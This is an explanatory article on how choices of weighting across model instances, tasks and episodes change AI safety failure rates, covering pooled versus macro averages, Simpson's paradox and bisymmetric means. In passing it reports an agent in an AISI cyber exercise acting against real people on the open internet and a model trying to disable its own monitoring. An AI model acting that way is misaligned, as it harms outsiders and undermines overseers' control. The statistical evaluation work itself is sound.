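# How the weighting of model instances, tasks and episodes changes AI failure rates

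## What does a failure rate average over?

A failure rate is the share of attempts in which an AI system does something its evaluators have defined as a failure, such as leaking a password, sabotaging code or carrying out a request it should refuse. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers use these rates to compare systems and to judge whether a system is safe enough to release. In most evaluations, several systems or several copies of one system attempt many different tasks, and some tasks are repeated more often than others. Evaluators must therefore decide how much each result counts towards the overall percentage. In the invented example below, the same results give a failure rate of 25% under one reasonable rule and 55% under another.

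### Episodes, tasks and model instances

An *episode* is one attempt by a model at one task, from the start to a graded outcome. For example, an AI agent works through a simulated company mailbox for an hour, and a grader then checks whether it sent a confidential message to an outsider. Papers also call this a run, a rollout or a trial. Where an episode ends, and how to treat one that breaks off, depend on the study's definition. *RoboAware* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests robot-control programs in simulation. It defines an episode as one pairing of a task with a scene seed (a number that fixes the starting layout), and keeps episodes that crash or run out of time in the denominator. *SEAGym* (2026), an environment for testing agents that modify themselves, scores an episode on its verified result and logs timeouts and software exceptions separately.

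A *failure* describes a whole episode: the agent either leaked the message during that hour or did not. Counting harmful acts gives a different number, because an agent that misbehaves five times in one run adds five to the count of actions but only one to the count of failed episodes. On July 28, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) halted a cyber-attack exercise it was running, after an agent had begun to act against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

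The verdict also depends on what the grader looks for. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 replies from each of several models to the same 90 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish at a rate of 6.10%. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but failed to refuse at a rate of 14.14%, well above GPT-OSS. The comparison between the two models therefore depends on whether "failure" covers gibberish, missing refusals or both. Weighting can't correct for grading the wrong thing, so failure has to be defined before the weights are chosen.

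A *task* is one fixed problem or scenario that a model can attempt many times, such as a particular mailbox containing a particular confidential message. A *task family* is a group of similar tasks, such as a dozen versions of the mailbox scenario that differ only in who asks for the message and how politely.

A *model instance* is one separately counted copy or version of a system. It may be one of a thousand copies of an agent running side by side in a company, one configuration of a model (say, with its misuse filters switched off), or the product of one training run. *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) averages over training runs, using robot models trained independently with the same recipe and different random seeds. In the AISI exercise, the natural instances are the seven models under test.

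Much of the literature, however, uses "instance" for a test item. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses "instance" for a specific task that the agent must complete, "sample" for a single attempt at it, and "scenario" for a set of tools and a starting state that many tasks share, as in a simulated shop or hospital. Its "per-instance pass rate" is therefore a rate for one task, and anyone who takes it for a rate per copy of the model will mistake what it averages over.

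A *cell* is all the episodes of one model instance on one task. If the third copy of the agent attempted the seventh mailbox 20 times and leaked the message in 4 of them, that cell has a failure rate of 20%. Every average below multiplies each cell's failure rate by a *weight* and adds the results. The weights sum to one, so a cell with a weight of 0.25 counts for a quarter of the average.

### What the number is meant to estimate

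An *estimand* is the quantity that an estimate is meant to approximate, and its definition includes the population. For the mailbox agent, one estimand is its mean failure probability over the twelve test mailboxes. Another is the probability that it leaks a message from a mailbox picked at random from those of paying customers. The same episodes might be used to estimate either, but with different weights and very different confidence. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more independent attempts can estimate the mean over a fixed set of test tasks as precisely as desired, but even perfect knowledge of those tasks leaves uncertainty about untested ones.

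In their toy example, the weights come from how often an agent is asked to do each task. The agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on a hard task, which makes up three quarters of the requests, and 0.8 on an easier task, which makes up the rest. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the two tasks were equally common, the overall rate would be 0.5, even though the agent would be no better at either task.

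Real extrapolations depend on a choice of this kind, even when it is unstated. The prompt stress test averages the failure rates of its 90 prompts and multiplies the result by a volume of requests to get an expected number of incidents. That works if real requests resemble the 90 prompts and arrive in roughly equal proportions. If most users send only the harmless-looking ones, the forecast will be wrong even when the failure rate for each prompt is exact.

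Sometimes a pooled score has no estimand. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a paper on automatically labelling grievances in text, draws some of its test sentences because a keyword list flags them and others because it does not. The paper states that a score pooled over an arbitrary mixture of the two groups "estimates no well-defined quantity". Even if the labels are right, the proportions reflect only how many sentences of each kind the researchers happened to collect. The same objection applies to an AI safety evaluation that pools episodes from whichever tasks its staff happened to run.

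### Five averages of one table

In this invented example, an evaluator tests two model instances, A and B, on two tasks. Instance A makes 90 attempts at task 1 and 10 at task 2. Instance B makes 20 attempts at task 2 and never attempts task 1.

| Failures / episodes | Task 1 | Task 2 | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance A | 9 / 90 (10%) | 5 / 10 (50%) | 14 / 100 (14%) |
| Instance B | none attempted | 16 / 20 (80%) | 16 / 20 (80%) |
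| Both instances | 9 / 90 (10%) | 21 / 30 (70%) | 30 / 120 (25%) |

The *episode-weighted rate* is the total number of failures divided by the total number of episodes, across all rows and columns. Here it is (9 + 5 + 16) / (90 + 10 + 20) = 30 / 120, or 25%.

To calculate the *task-weighted rate*, the evaluator pools the episodes of each task and gives the two tasks equal weight. Task 1 has a failure rate of 9 / 90 = 10%, and Task 2 has a failure rate of (5 + 16) / (10 + 20) = 21 / 30 = 70%. The task-weighted rate is the mean of the two, 40%.

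The *instance-weighted rate* is the mean of the failure rates in each row, with one row per instance. Instance A fails (9 + 5) / (90 + 10) = 14% of its episodes and instance B fails 16 / 20 = 80%, so the mean is 47%.

The *instances-first average* ignores how many episodes each cell rate is based on. It first averages the cell rates within each task, over the instances that attempted that task, and then averages the results across tasks. Only A attempted task 1, so the average there is A's 10%. On task 2, the mean of A's 50% and B's 80% is 65%. Averaging 10% and 65% over the two tasks gives 37.5%.

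The *tasks-first average* reverses the order, averaging over tasks within each instance and then over instances. A's cell rates of 10% and 50% average to 30%, and B's only cell has a rate of 80%, so the tasks-first average is 55%.

So the evaluator can report 25%, 37.5%, 40%, 47% or 55%, and anyone with the table of counts can reproduce all five. None of them contains an arithmetical error. Each is a weighted mean of the same three cell rates, 10%, 50% and 80%, and only the weights differ:

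| Average | Weight of A on task 1 (10%) | Weight of A on task 2 (50%) | Weight of B on task 2 (80%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode-weighted | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 25% |
| Instances-first | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 37.5% |
| Task-weighted | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 40% |
| Instance-weighted | 9/20 | 1/20 | 1/2 | 47% |
| Tasks-first | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 55% |

In the task-weighted row, each task gets half the total weight. Task 1 has one cell, which gets the full 1/2. Task 2's half is split in proportion to episodes, 10 for A and 20 for B, so A's cell gets 1/6 and B's gets 1/3. The average is 1/2 × 10% + 1/6 × 50% + 1/3 × 80% = 40%, as before. The other rows are calculated the same way, and the weights in each row sum to one. A's cell on task 1 has three quarters of the weight in the episode-weighted rate (25%) and one quarter in the tasks-first rate (55%), which explains much of the gap between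 them.

Each of these percentages is the chance that a randomly chosen episode fails, but they differ in how the episode is chosen. For the 25%, each of the 120 episodes in the table is equally likely to be chosen. For the 55%, we pick an instance at random, then one of the tasks it attempted, then one of its attempts at that task. Both methods are legitimate but suit different purposes, and readers can't tell from the term "failure rate" alone which one the evaluator meant.

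### Micro and macro averages

Many papers use the older names *micro average* and *macro average*. A micro average pools the smallest units, here the episodes, so it equals the episode-weighted rate. A macro average takes the rate for each larger group and then averages those rates with equal weight. *RoboSeed* (2026), an evaluation of robot-control models, gives formulas for both. If a model succeeds in s of its n episodes on a task, the macro average is the mean of s / n over the tasks, and the micro average is the sum of s over all tasks divided by the sum of n. Failure rates follow the same formulas. Zhao and colleagues show that the micro average is itself a weighted mean of the task rates, with each task weighted by its share of the episodes, and they call the two averages "different estimands" wherever tasks have unequal numbers of episodes.

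The term "macro average" doesn't specify which groups count equally. In the invented table, the task-weighted 40% and the instance-weighted 47% are both macro averages. SEAGym reports macro averages over domains by default, so that a domain with many tasks does not dominate the score. Zhou and colleagues point to another possible grouping, by benchmark. Their material has 80 tasks from one robot benchmark, 16 from another and 4 from a third. If each benchmark had equal weight, each task in the smallest set would count 20 times as much as each task in the largest. A paper could call this a macro average, or use the same term for an average that weights every task equally.

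### Why the counts are uneven

If every cell held the same number of episodes, all five averages would agree. Some evaluations are designed this way. RoboSeed, for example, runs 100 episodes on every task in each scene of one of its benchmarks. But equal counts take money and planning, and counts can become unequal in several ways.

Failures can reduce the number of attempts that a failure rate averages over. In the robot benchmark CALVIN, which RoboSeed also uses, the robot works through a chain of up to five subtasks, and a failed subtask ends the chain. Robots therefore attempt later subtasks less often, and only after completing all the earlier ones. A similar problem arises when long agent episodes crash or exhaust their budget and the evaluator drops them without a rerun.

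Other imbalances come from the design. Zhao and colleagues use a benchmark whose official configuration prescribes different numbers of episodes for different tasks. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests whether a coding agent can take over from a state that another agent has left behind, and it has one to three such states per task. It averages within each task before averaging across tasks, so a task with three states counts no more than a task with one. In safety work, evaluators also tend to repeat interesting scenarios. An evaluator who sees a model try to disable its own monitoring is likely to run that scenario another fifty times, and the log then combines those fifty episodes with single attempts at less interesting tasks.

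Model instances also run for different lengths of time. An agent that handles customer mail for a month produces far more episodes than one that runs for a day. In AISI's exercise, 43 of the 122 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, 35 involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models shared the remaining 44. AISI terminated every run within an hour of the security alert, and an emergency stop like this leaves each model with however many runs it had by then.

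Finally, some cells are empty because the attempt is impossible. Two of the robot policies that Zhou and colleagues test cannot operate the two-armed robot in one of the benchmarks, and each policy's "overall" success rate is the mean of only the columns where it has results. One of the two, π0.5, scores 9.8% over nine columns. FastWAM, which can operate the two-armed robot, scores 81.9% on it and 14.2% over all ten columns. Over the nine columns they share, FastWAM averages 6.7%, which puts it behind π0.5.

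## When do different averages of the same results disagree, and by how much?

The five averages of the invented table range from 25% to 55% because the evaluator ran very different numbers of episodes in the three cells and because instance B never attempted task 1. Simple arithmetic gives the size of each effect, and a good design can prevent either one. This arithmetic applies only to means. Maxima, medians and other summaries that aren't weighted sums behave differently, even when no cell is empty.

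### The weights behind each average

Call the three cells A1, A2 and B2, after the instance and the task. Every average of the table then has the form

w(A1) × 10% + w(A2) × 50% + w(B2) × 80%.

In a stepwise average, a cell's weight is the product of its shares at the two steps. If we average over tasks first, each instance has a share of 1/2, so A1 and A2 get weights of 1/4 each, while B2, the only cell for instance B, gets 1/2. If we average over instances first, each task has a share of 1/2, so A1, the only cell for task 1, gets 1/2, while A2 and B2 get 1/4 each.

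The same reasoning gives the weights for a table of any size:

- tasks-first: 1 / (number of instances × number of tasks that the cell's instance attempted)
- instances-first: 1 / (number of tasks × number of instances that attempted the cell's task)

Neither formula contains the number of episodes in the cell.

The weights are never negative and sum to one, so every weighted average lies between the lowest and highest cell rates. In the invented table, those rates are 10% and 80%, so two weightings can give averages up to 70 percentage points apart. If every cell rate lay between 2% and 4%, the averages could differ by at most two percentage points.

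A tighter limit applies to any two particular weightings. Their averages can differ by at most the share of weight that moves between cells, multiplied by the range of the cell rates. Between the episode-weighted and the tasks-first average, the weight of A1 falls from 3/4 to 1/4, so half of the weight moves to other cells. The cell rates have a range of 70 points, so the two averages can differ by at most 35 points. They differ by 30 because some of the weight moves to A2, which has a failure rate of 50%, instead of B2, which has a rate of 80%.

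Partial decisions about the weights also narrow the range. If the evaluator decides only that the two tasks count equally, A1 has a weight of 1/2, and the average lies between 30% and 45% however the other half is split between A2 and B2. If the evaluator instead decides only that the two instances count equally, B2 has a weight of 1/2, and the average lies between 45% and 65%.

### Why the order does not matter on a complete grid

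Suppose that B now makes 5 attempts at task 1 and fails 2 of them. The grid is then complete:

| Failure rate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance A | 10% (9 / 90) | 50% (5 / 10) | 30% |
| Instance B | 40% (2 / 5) | 80% (16 / 20) | 60% |
| Mean over instances | 25% | 65% | 45% |

The average of the right-hand column and the average of the bottom row are both 45%, even though one cell holds 90 episodes and another holds 5.

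On any complete grid, averaging over tasks first gives the same overall failure rate as averaging over instances first, provided that each cell's weight is an instance weight multiplied by a task weight. Let aᵢ be the weight of instance i, bⱼ the weight of task j, and rᵢⱼ the failure rate in their cell, with each set of weights summing to one. Averaging over tasks first gives Σⱼ bⱼrᵢⱼ for each instance, and averaging those results over instances gives Σᵢ aᵢ(Σⱼ bⱼrᵢⱼ), which is the sum of aᵢbⱼrᵢⱼ over all the cells. Averaging over instances first gives Σⱼ bⱼ(Σᵢ aᵢrᵢⱼ), which expands to the same sum.

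The proof also holds for unequal weights. If A accounts for 80% of the copies in use and task 1 for 75% of the requests to each copy, averaging over tasks first gives a failure rate of 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20% for A and 50% for B. The overall rate is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%. Averaging over instances first gives 16% for task 1 and 56% for task 2, and the overall rate is again 0.75 × 16% + 0.25 × 56% = 26%.

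Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove a closely related result for classifiers, programs that attach labels to examples. Their table has a row for each example and a column for each label, and each cell holds the squared gap between the predicted probability and the truth. Averaging by row, by column or over all cells gives the same number, because every cell has the same fixed divisor. Different averages of precision (the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct) can disagree, because each column has its own divisor.

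For the same reason, the result doesn't cover averages that pool episodes at some step. In the completed table, the failure rate is 40.8% when weighted by task, 43% when weighted by instance and 25.6% when weighted by episode. Pooling weights each cell by its episode count, and those counts equal an instance weight times a task weight only if every instance divides its episodes among the tasks in the same proportions. That would be true if A had made 90 and 30 attempts at the two tasks and B had made 30 and 10.

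AI systems in ordinary use rarely do the same mix of tasks. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, study 7,156 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from five AI coding agents. Bug fixes make up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests but 22.3% of Claude Code's, and more than half of Claude Code's pull requests add new features. Because the mix differs between agents, no single set of task weights describes them all.

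### What an average assumes about an empty cell

In the original table, where B never attempted task 1, the two orders of averaging give 55% and 37.5%. Skipping an empty cell when taking a mean gives the same result as filling it with the mean of the other values. The two orders disagree because they in effect fill the cell with different values.

Let x be the failure rate that B would have had on task 1. With equal weights, the average over the full grid would be (10% + 50% + 80% + x) / 4, or 35% + x/4. The tasks-first average in effect sets x to 80%, B's mean over the tasks it attempted, which gives 55%. This amounts to assuming that task 1 is as hard for B as task 2, although A failed far less often on task 1. The instances-first average in effect sets x to 10%, the mean on task 1 over the instances that attempted it, which gives 37.5%. This amounts to assuming that B is as reliable as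 A on task 1, although B failed much more often than A on task 2.

An *additive model* uses both pieces of information. It assumes that the gap between two instances is the same number of percentage points on every task. B's failure rate is 30 points above A's on task 2, so the model puts B at 10% + 30% = 40% on task 1, and the average comes to 45%. The two ranges above, for equal tasks and for equal instances, meet at this value because substituting 10% + 80% − 50% for x cancels out the 50%. That leaves A1 and B2 with weights of 1/2 each and A2 with none, so the additive answer would be 45% whatever A's failure rate on task 2.

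Additivity is an assumption. On task 2, B fails 1.6 times as often as A. If that ratio held on task 1, x would be 16% and the average 39%. If the ratio of their odds of failure (failures divided by successes) held instead, x would be about 31% and the average about 43%. All of these models fit the three observed rates perfectly, so the evaluator can't choose between them using the table alone. Some tables do rule out additivity, though. If B had failed only 20% of its attempts at task 2, the additive model would have predicted a failure rate of −20% on task 1.

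Without any assumptions, x can be anything from 0% to 100%, so the average over the full grid lies between 35% and 60%. The earlier limits of 10% and 80% apply only to averages of the observed cells and don't restrict the value of an unobserved cell.

On a larger grid with equal weights, the gap between the two orders is a sum over the empty cells. Each empty cell contributes the mean of its instance minus the mean of its task, divided by the number of cells in the grid, including empty ones. In the invented table, the only empty cell contributes (80 − 10) / 4 = 17.5 points, which is the whole gap. Because the two means can differ by at most 100 points, the gap in percentage points cannot exceed the percentage of cells that are empty.

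Some missing results have little effect on the overall average. Pinna and colleagues compare five agents on nine types of work, which gives 45 combinations. One has no data, because Claude Code has no pull requests that change the automated build-and-test pipeline. Averaging each agent's results first in effect fills that gap with Claude Code's average on the other eight types of work, while averaging each type of work first fills it with the other four agents' average on pipeline changes. The order of averaging can therefore change the overall acceptance rate by at most 100 / 45, or about 2.2 points. If the two filled-in values differed by 20 points, the overall rate would change by less than half a point.

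Empty cells affect comparisons of single systems more, because each empty cell is a larger part of a system's average. Zhou and colleagues leave the two-armed robot, which π0.5 cannot operate, out of that policy's average and get a success rate of 9.8% over the other nine columns. This is equivalent to assuming that π0.5 would also succeed 9.8% of the time on the two-armed robot. If that robot is instead counted as failure every time, the average over all ten columns is 8.8%.

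### How group sizes pull the pooled rate

The other cause of disagreement is the number of episodes. Suppose the results fall into K groups, such as tasks or instances, and group k has nₖ episodes and failure rate rₖ. The pooled rate is Σ nₖrₖ / Σ nₖ. Dividing the top and bottom by K gives the mean of nₖrₖ divided by the mean group size.

The *covariance* of size and rate is the average, over the groups, of the product of their deviations from their own means. It is positive if larger groups tend to have higher failure rates and negative if they tend to have lower ones. By a standard identity, the mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance. Dividing by the mean size gives

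pooled rate = equal-weight rate + covariance of size and rate / mean size.

In the invented table, the two tasks have 90 and 30 episodes and failure rates of 10% and 70%. The mean size is 60 and the mean rate is 40%. Task 1 is 30 episodes above the mean size and 30 points below the mean rate, and task 2 is the reverse. The product of the two deviations is therefore −900 for each task, and the covariance, which is the mean of these products, is also −900. Dividing it by the mean size of 60 gives −15 points, and adding that to the mean rate of 40% gives the pooled rate of 25%. This formula needs the covariance computed with a divisor of K, the number of tasks. Many statistical programs divide by K − 1 by default, which would double the correction and give a pooled rate of 10%.

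The correction also equals the product of the correlation between size and rate, the standard deviation of the rates, and the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean. For the two tasks, that is −1 × 30 points × 0.5 = −15 points. If any factor is zero, the pooled and equal-weight rates agree. If the standard deviation of the sizes is only 10% of their mean, the correction can't exceed a tenth of the standard deviation of the rates.

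Prati and Johari state that the two averages agree for every possible set of group rates only if all the groups are the same size. For one particular set of results, they agree if and only if the covariance between group size and group rate is zero, which can happen by chance. An evaluator can guarantee only equal group sizes in advance. Zhao and colleagues apply the same rule to separately trained copies of a robot model. Pooling the episodes of all copies is sure to match the average of the copies' own rates only when each copy has the same total number of episodes.

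The identity also works within a row or a column of the table, and repeated use of it connects all five averages:

| From | To | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks-first, 55% | Instance-weighted, 47% | −8 points | A made most of its attempts at task 1, where it fails less |
| Instance-weighted, 47% | Episode-weighted, 25% | −22 points | A has five times as many episodes as B and fails less |
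| Instances-first, 37.5% | Task-weighted, 40% | +2.5 points | On task 2, B has twice as many episodes as A and fails more |
| Task-weighted, 40% | Episode-weighted, 25% | −15 points | Task 1 has three times as many episodes as task 2 and a lower failure rate |

Unequal episode counts account for all four of these changes. The remaining 17.5-point difference, between the tasks-first and instances-first averages, comes from the empty cell.

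The difference between the averages can be much smaller in real data. *CHI-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on healthcare administration and sorts its tasks into easy, moderate and hard bands. In care management, agents succeed in 11.5% of 270 easy trials, 8.9% of 630 moderate trials and 4.4% of 1,350 hard trials. The pooled success rate is 6.5%, while the equal-weight mean of the three bands is 8.3%. In utilisation management, where insurers review requests for treatment, the hard band has the fewest trials, so the pooled rate (18.6%) is higher than the equal-weight mean (17.7%). In prior authorisation, where providers ask insurers to approve a treatment, the two averages differ by about 0.1 percentage points.

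The care-management failure rates, 93.5% and 91.7%, look almost the same, but the corresponding success rates are 6.5% and 8.3%, and the first is about a fifth lower than the second. The same gap in points matters more when the rates are small, as they often are for serious safety failures. The three *CHI-Bench* domains each have 2,250 trials, so pooling them gives exactly the mean of their pooled success rates, about 12.8%, even though those rates range from 6.5% to 18.6%.

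A small group with an unusual rate can have a larger effect. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example of a classifier that sorts 100 items from classes of 50, 30 and 20. It classifies 80% of all items correctly, but only half of those in the smallest class. Weighting the classes equally lowers its score to 74.4%.

### Simpson's paradox

So far each comparison has been between two averages of one set of results. When an evaluator compares two systems, each may have its own correction, and the corrections can point in opposite directions. Suppose systems X and Y each run 100 episodes on the same two tasks:

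| Failures / episodes | Easy task | Hard task | Pooled | Equal weight per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 2 / 20 (10%) | 40 / 80 (50%) | 42 / 100 (42%) | 30% |
| System Y | 12 / 80 (15%) | 12 / 20 (60%) | 24 / 100 (24%) | 37.5% |

X fails less often than Y on both the easy and the hard task, yet its pooled failure rate is 18 percentage points higher because the hard task made up four fifths of X's episodes and only one fifth of Y's. By the covariance identity, X's pooled rate is 12 points above its equal-weight rate, and Y's is 13.5 points below its own. If X's episodes stayed the same, Y would have the lower pooled rate as long as hard episodes made up less than 60% of Y's total.

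This kind of reversal is called *Simpson's paradox*, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had mentioned similar effects around 1900 (Dai and Wang, 2025, *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*). Charpentier (2025), in *When Numbers Mislead Us*, gives an example from a 1986 study of women's death rates in Sweden and Costa Rica. Sweden had the lower rate at every age but the higher rate overall, 9.29 against 8.12 deaths per thousand. These results don't contradict each other, because Sweden's population was much older.

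The reversal can happen only if the task weights differ between the two systems. Y's failure rate is 5 points higher than X's on the easy task and 10 points higher on the hard one. If both systems have the same task weights, the difference between their averages is a weighted mean of 5 and 10, so Y's average failure rate must be between 5 and 10 points higher. In general, a system that does better on every task also does better on average whenever both systems have the same task weights.

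*Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) describes a milder version, Yule's association paradox, in which a difference appears in the combined data although no subgroup shows one. Suppose X and Y both fail 10% of easy episodes and 50% of hard ones. With the mixes in the table, X's pooled failure rate is 42% and Y's is 18%, and the entire 24-point gap comes from the choice of tasks.

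A large dataset of AI-written code contains a near-complete reversal. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, examine 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and ask how often projects accept, or merge, them. They compare pull requests that credit a co-author, in practice usually a human, with those that credit none. Pooled over the agents, projects merged 53.8% of the co-authored pull requests and 79.8% of the others, so human involvement appears to do harm. The figures for each agent look very different:

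| Agent | Pull requests | Share co-authored | Merged, co-authored | Merged, others | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% | −4.4 |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% | +41.2 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% | +33.5 |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% | +3.7 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% | +5.1 |

Codex has a high merge rate and almost never credits a co-author. It supplies about 94% of the pull requests without a co-author and about 2% of those with one, so the pooled comparison is largely between Codex and the other agents. Giving each agent the same weight in both groups removes that effect. The merge rate is then about 8 points higher for co-authored pull requests if each agent counts in proportion to its total number of pull requests across both groups, and about 16 points higher if the five agents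 count equally.

Codex does not show the reversal, so this case does not meet Dai and Wang's strict definition, which requires a reversal in every subgroup. Yu and colleagues require a reversal in only a majority of subgroups. The differences for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code are also small enough to be due to chance.

The reversed result doesn't show that human co-authors help, either. When Yu and colleagues compare pull requests within the same repository (the store of one project's code), the advantage of having a human co-author shrinks from 33.5 points to 1.6 for Devin. Many of Copilot's pull requests without a co-author are unfinished drafts with a single saved change. Among Copilot's pull requests with several saved changes, again compared within repositories, the advantage is 4.8 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. That comparison includes only 38 pull requests without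 a co-author and could reliably detect only a difference of about 22 points or more, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

A breakdown by one factor may therefore be as misleading as the pooled figure. Dai and Wang prove that, for any number of factors, they can construct data in which the conclusion reverses each time another factor is added to the comparison. In their example, one treatment succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%. When the patients are split by one factor, the first treatment does worse in both groups, at 20% against 35% and 89% against 94%. Splitting them further by a second factor puts it ahead in all four groups, and adding a third puts it behind in all eight. The construction is artificial, and it depends on the factors being unevenly spread between the treatments. An evaluator can prevent the choice of task from causing such a reversal by running every system on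 the same tasks the same number of times.

### When each system wins on some tasks

Even when two systems are scored with the same weights, the choice of weights can change which one ranks first, unless one system is better in every category. In Pinna and colleagues' data, projects accepted 77.9% of Codex's pull requests and 61.6% of Devin's, but among pull requests that add or change tests, they accepted 59.6% of Codex's and 64.7% of Devin's. A buyer who mostly needs tests could reasonably give those pull requests more weight for both agents and rank Devin first.

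Bugni, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes*, give an example in which two averages of the same results have opposite signs. A policy raises outcomes by 1 unit for every pupil in schools with 40 pupils and lowers them by 2 units for every pupil in schools with 10 pupils, and the two kinds of school are equally common. The average effect per school is (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5. Four fifths of the pupils attend large schools, so the average effect per pupil is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.4.

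A researcher who studies only some of the pupils may get neither answer. With 10 pupils from each large school and 5 from each small one, the pooled effect is exactly zero. Bugni and colleagues calculate that other sample sizes could produce any result between −1.72 and +0.93. The same problem arises when an evaluator pools episodes to test a new safety filter that prevents failures on some tasks and causes them on others. The number of repeats on each task can then determine whether the filter appears to work.

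## When does the order of averaging matter even with complete data?

On a complete grid, the order of averaging doesn't matter as long as both steps are arithmetic means with fixed weights. But safety evaluations often need a different summary at one of the steps, such as the failure rate of the worst instance, the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts, or the number of episodes before the first failure. The order can then change the answer even if every cell holds the same number of episodes.

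### Averages that give the same result in either order

In the completed version of the invented grid, A fails 10% of its episodes on task 1 and 50% on task 2, while B fails 40% and 80%. The arithmetic mean is 45% in either order. The geometric mean, which for two rates is the square root of their product, doesn't depend on the order either. Averaging over tasks first gives 22.4% for A and 56.6% for B, and averaging over instances first gives 20% for task 1 and 63.2% for task 2. The geometric mean of either pair is 35.6%, because both orders give the fourth root of the product of all four rates.

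Mathematicians call this property *bisymmetry*. A function M that combines two numbers into one is bisymmetric if

M(M(a₁, a₂), M(b₁, b₂)) = M(M(a₁, b₁), M(a₂, b₂))

whatever the four numbers are. If a₁ and a₂ are A's rates on the two tasks and b₁ and b₂ are B's, the left side combines each row first and the right side combines each column first. The definition for larger grids is the same: rows then columns must give the same result as columns then rows.

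The arithmetic and geometric means both belong to a family called the *quasi-arithmetic means*. To calculate one, we apply some function f to every rate, take the arithmetic mean of the results, and then undo f:

M(x₁, …, xₙ) = f⁻¹((f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) / n).

Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, lists the common members of the family. Four of them give these averages of the invented grid:

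| f(x) | Name of the mean | Average of 10%, 50%, 40% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/x | Harmonic | 25.4% |
| log x | Geometric | 35.6% |
| x | Arithmetic | 45% |
| x² | Quadratic | 51.5% |

None of these four results depends on the order of the steps. On the scale of f, a quasi-arithmetic mean is an arithmetic mean, so both orders give the mean of f over all the cells.

János Aczél proved a converse in 1948. His theorem concerns functions with four properties:

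- *Reflexive*: if every rate is 20%, the average is 20%.
- *Symmetric*: swapping two rates leaves the average unchanged.
- *Strictly increasing*: raising any one rate raises the average.
- *Continuous*: a tiny change in the rates can't make the average jump.

A function with all four properties is bisymmetric if and only if it is a quasi-arithmetic mean, which applies a function f to each value, takes the ordinary average of the results, and then applies the inverse of f. Here f must be continuous and either always rise or always fall. So an evaluator who wants these properties, and doesn't want the order of averaging to matter, can choose only f, the scale on which to average.

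An evaluator who uses geometric means must say whether they are means of failure rates or of success rates, because the two give different results. A's failure rates of 10% and 50% have a geometric mean of 22.4%. Its success rates of 90% and 50% have a geometric mean of 67.1%, which implies a failure rate of 32.9%. The arithmetic mean gives a failure rate of 30% either way. The geometric mean of the failure rates also falls to zero if any cell contains no failures, however high the rates in the other cells are.

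The geometric mean has the advantage of scaling with its inputs. If a new safety filter halves every cell's failure rate, the average also halves. Marichal reports a proof by Mitio Nagumo that the only quasi-arithmetic means of positive numbers with this property are the geometric mean and the *power means*, for which f(x) is x raised to a fixed power. The arithmetic, quadratic and harmonic means are power means with exponents of 1, 2 and −1.

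### Which conditions the theorem needs

Recent work has removed two of Aczél's four conditions, continuity and symmetry. Burai, Kiss and Szokol (2021), in *Characterization of Quasi-Arithmetic Means Without Regularity Condition*, proved that continuity follows from the other conditions when the function combines two numbers. Kiss and Shulman (2026), in *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity*, extended this to any fixed number of inputs, but still needed symmetry. Kiss and Okamura (2026), in *On Regularity-Free Characterization of Bisymmetric Means*, removed symmetry as well and showed that the function is then a *weighted* quasi-arithmetic mean, with positive weights that sum to one. Aczél had reached the same weighted form, but only by assuming continuity.

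Kiss and Okamura's proof builds a symmetric average from an asymmetric one. Let M be an average that gives its first input a weight of 3/4 and its second a weight of 1/4, and let the two rates be 10% and 50%. Start with a trial value t and replace it with M(M(t, 10%), M(50%, t)). If t starts at 10%, it becomes 17.5%, then about 22.2%, and further repeats bring it towards 30%, the midpoint. Kiss and Okamura prove that even when M is unknown, exactly one value of t stays the same under this replacement. That value is a symmetric average of the two rates, so by the 2021 theorem it has an f, and on the scale of that f, M is a weighted arithmetic mean.

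The other two conditions are both necessary. Without reflexivity, a bisymmetric, strictly increasing function can be discontinuous. If the function only has to be non-decreasing, rather than strictly increasing, Kiss and Okamura give an example that is reflexive, symmetric and bisymmetric but is neither continuous nor a quasi-arithmetic mean.

The maximum is another function that never decreases when a rate rises but isn't strictly increasing. If A's rate on task 1 rises from 10% to 20%, the largest rate in the grid is still 80%. The maximum is bisymmetric, because taking it over rows first or columns first gives the largest cell either way. It is not a quasi-arithmetic mean, although Marichal notes that it is the limit of the power means as the exponent grows.

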